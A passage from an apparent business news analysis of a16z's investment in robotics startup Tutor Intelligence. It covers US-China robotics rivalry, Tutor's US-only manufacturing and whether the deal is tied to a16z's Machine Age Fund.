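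National rivalry is another motive. a16z's *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* warns that China has become the world's central robotics power, and according to the IFR, China has five times as many working industrial robots as the United States. Tutor's promise to build all its robots in the US fits that concern and may help with politicians and some customers, but it could also make the robots more expensive than those of a rival that manufactures in Asia.

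Neither a16z nor Tutor has said which fund invested in Tutor, and nothing public connects the deal to a16z's new Machine Age Fund. The title of Gruenstein's post on the round, "Tutor Intelligence and the next age of machines", could suggest a link, as could Raghuram's part in a16z's discussion of the fund's launch. But a16z says the fund focuses on the infrastructure behind AI, such as chips, memory, networking, power and cooling, which has little to do with robots that stack cereal boxes.
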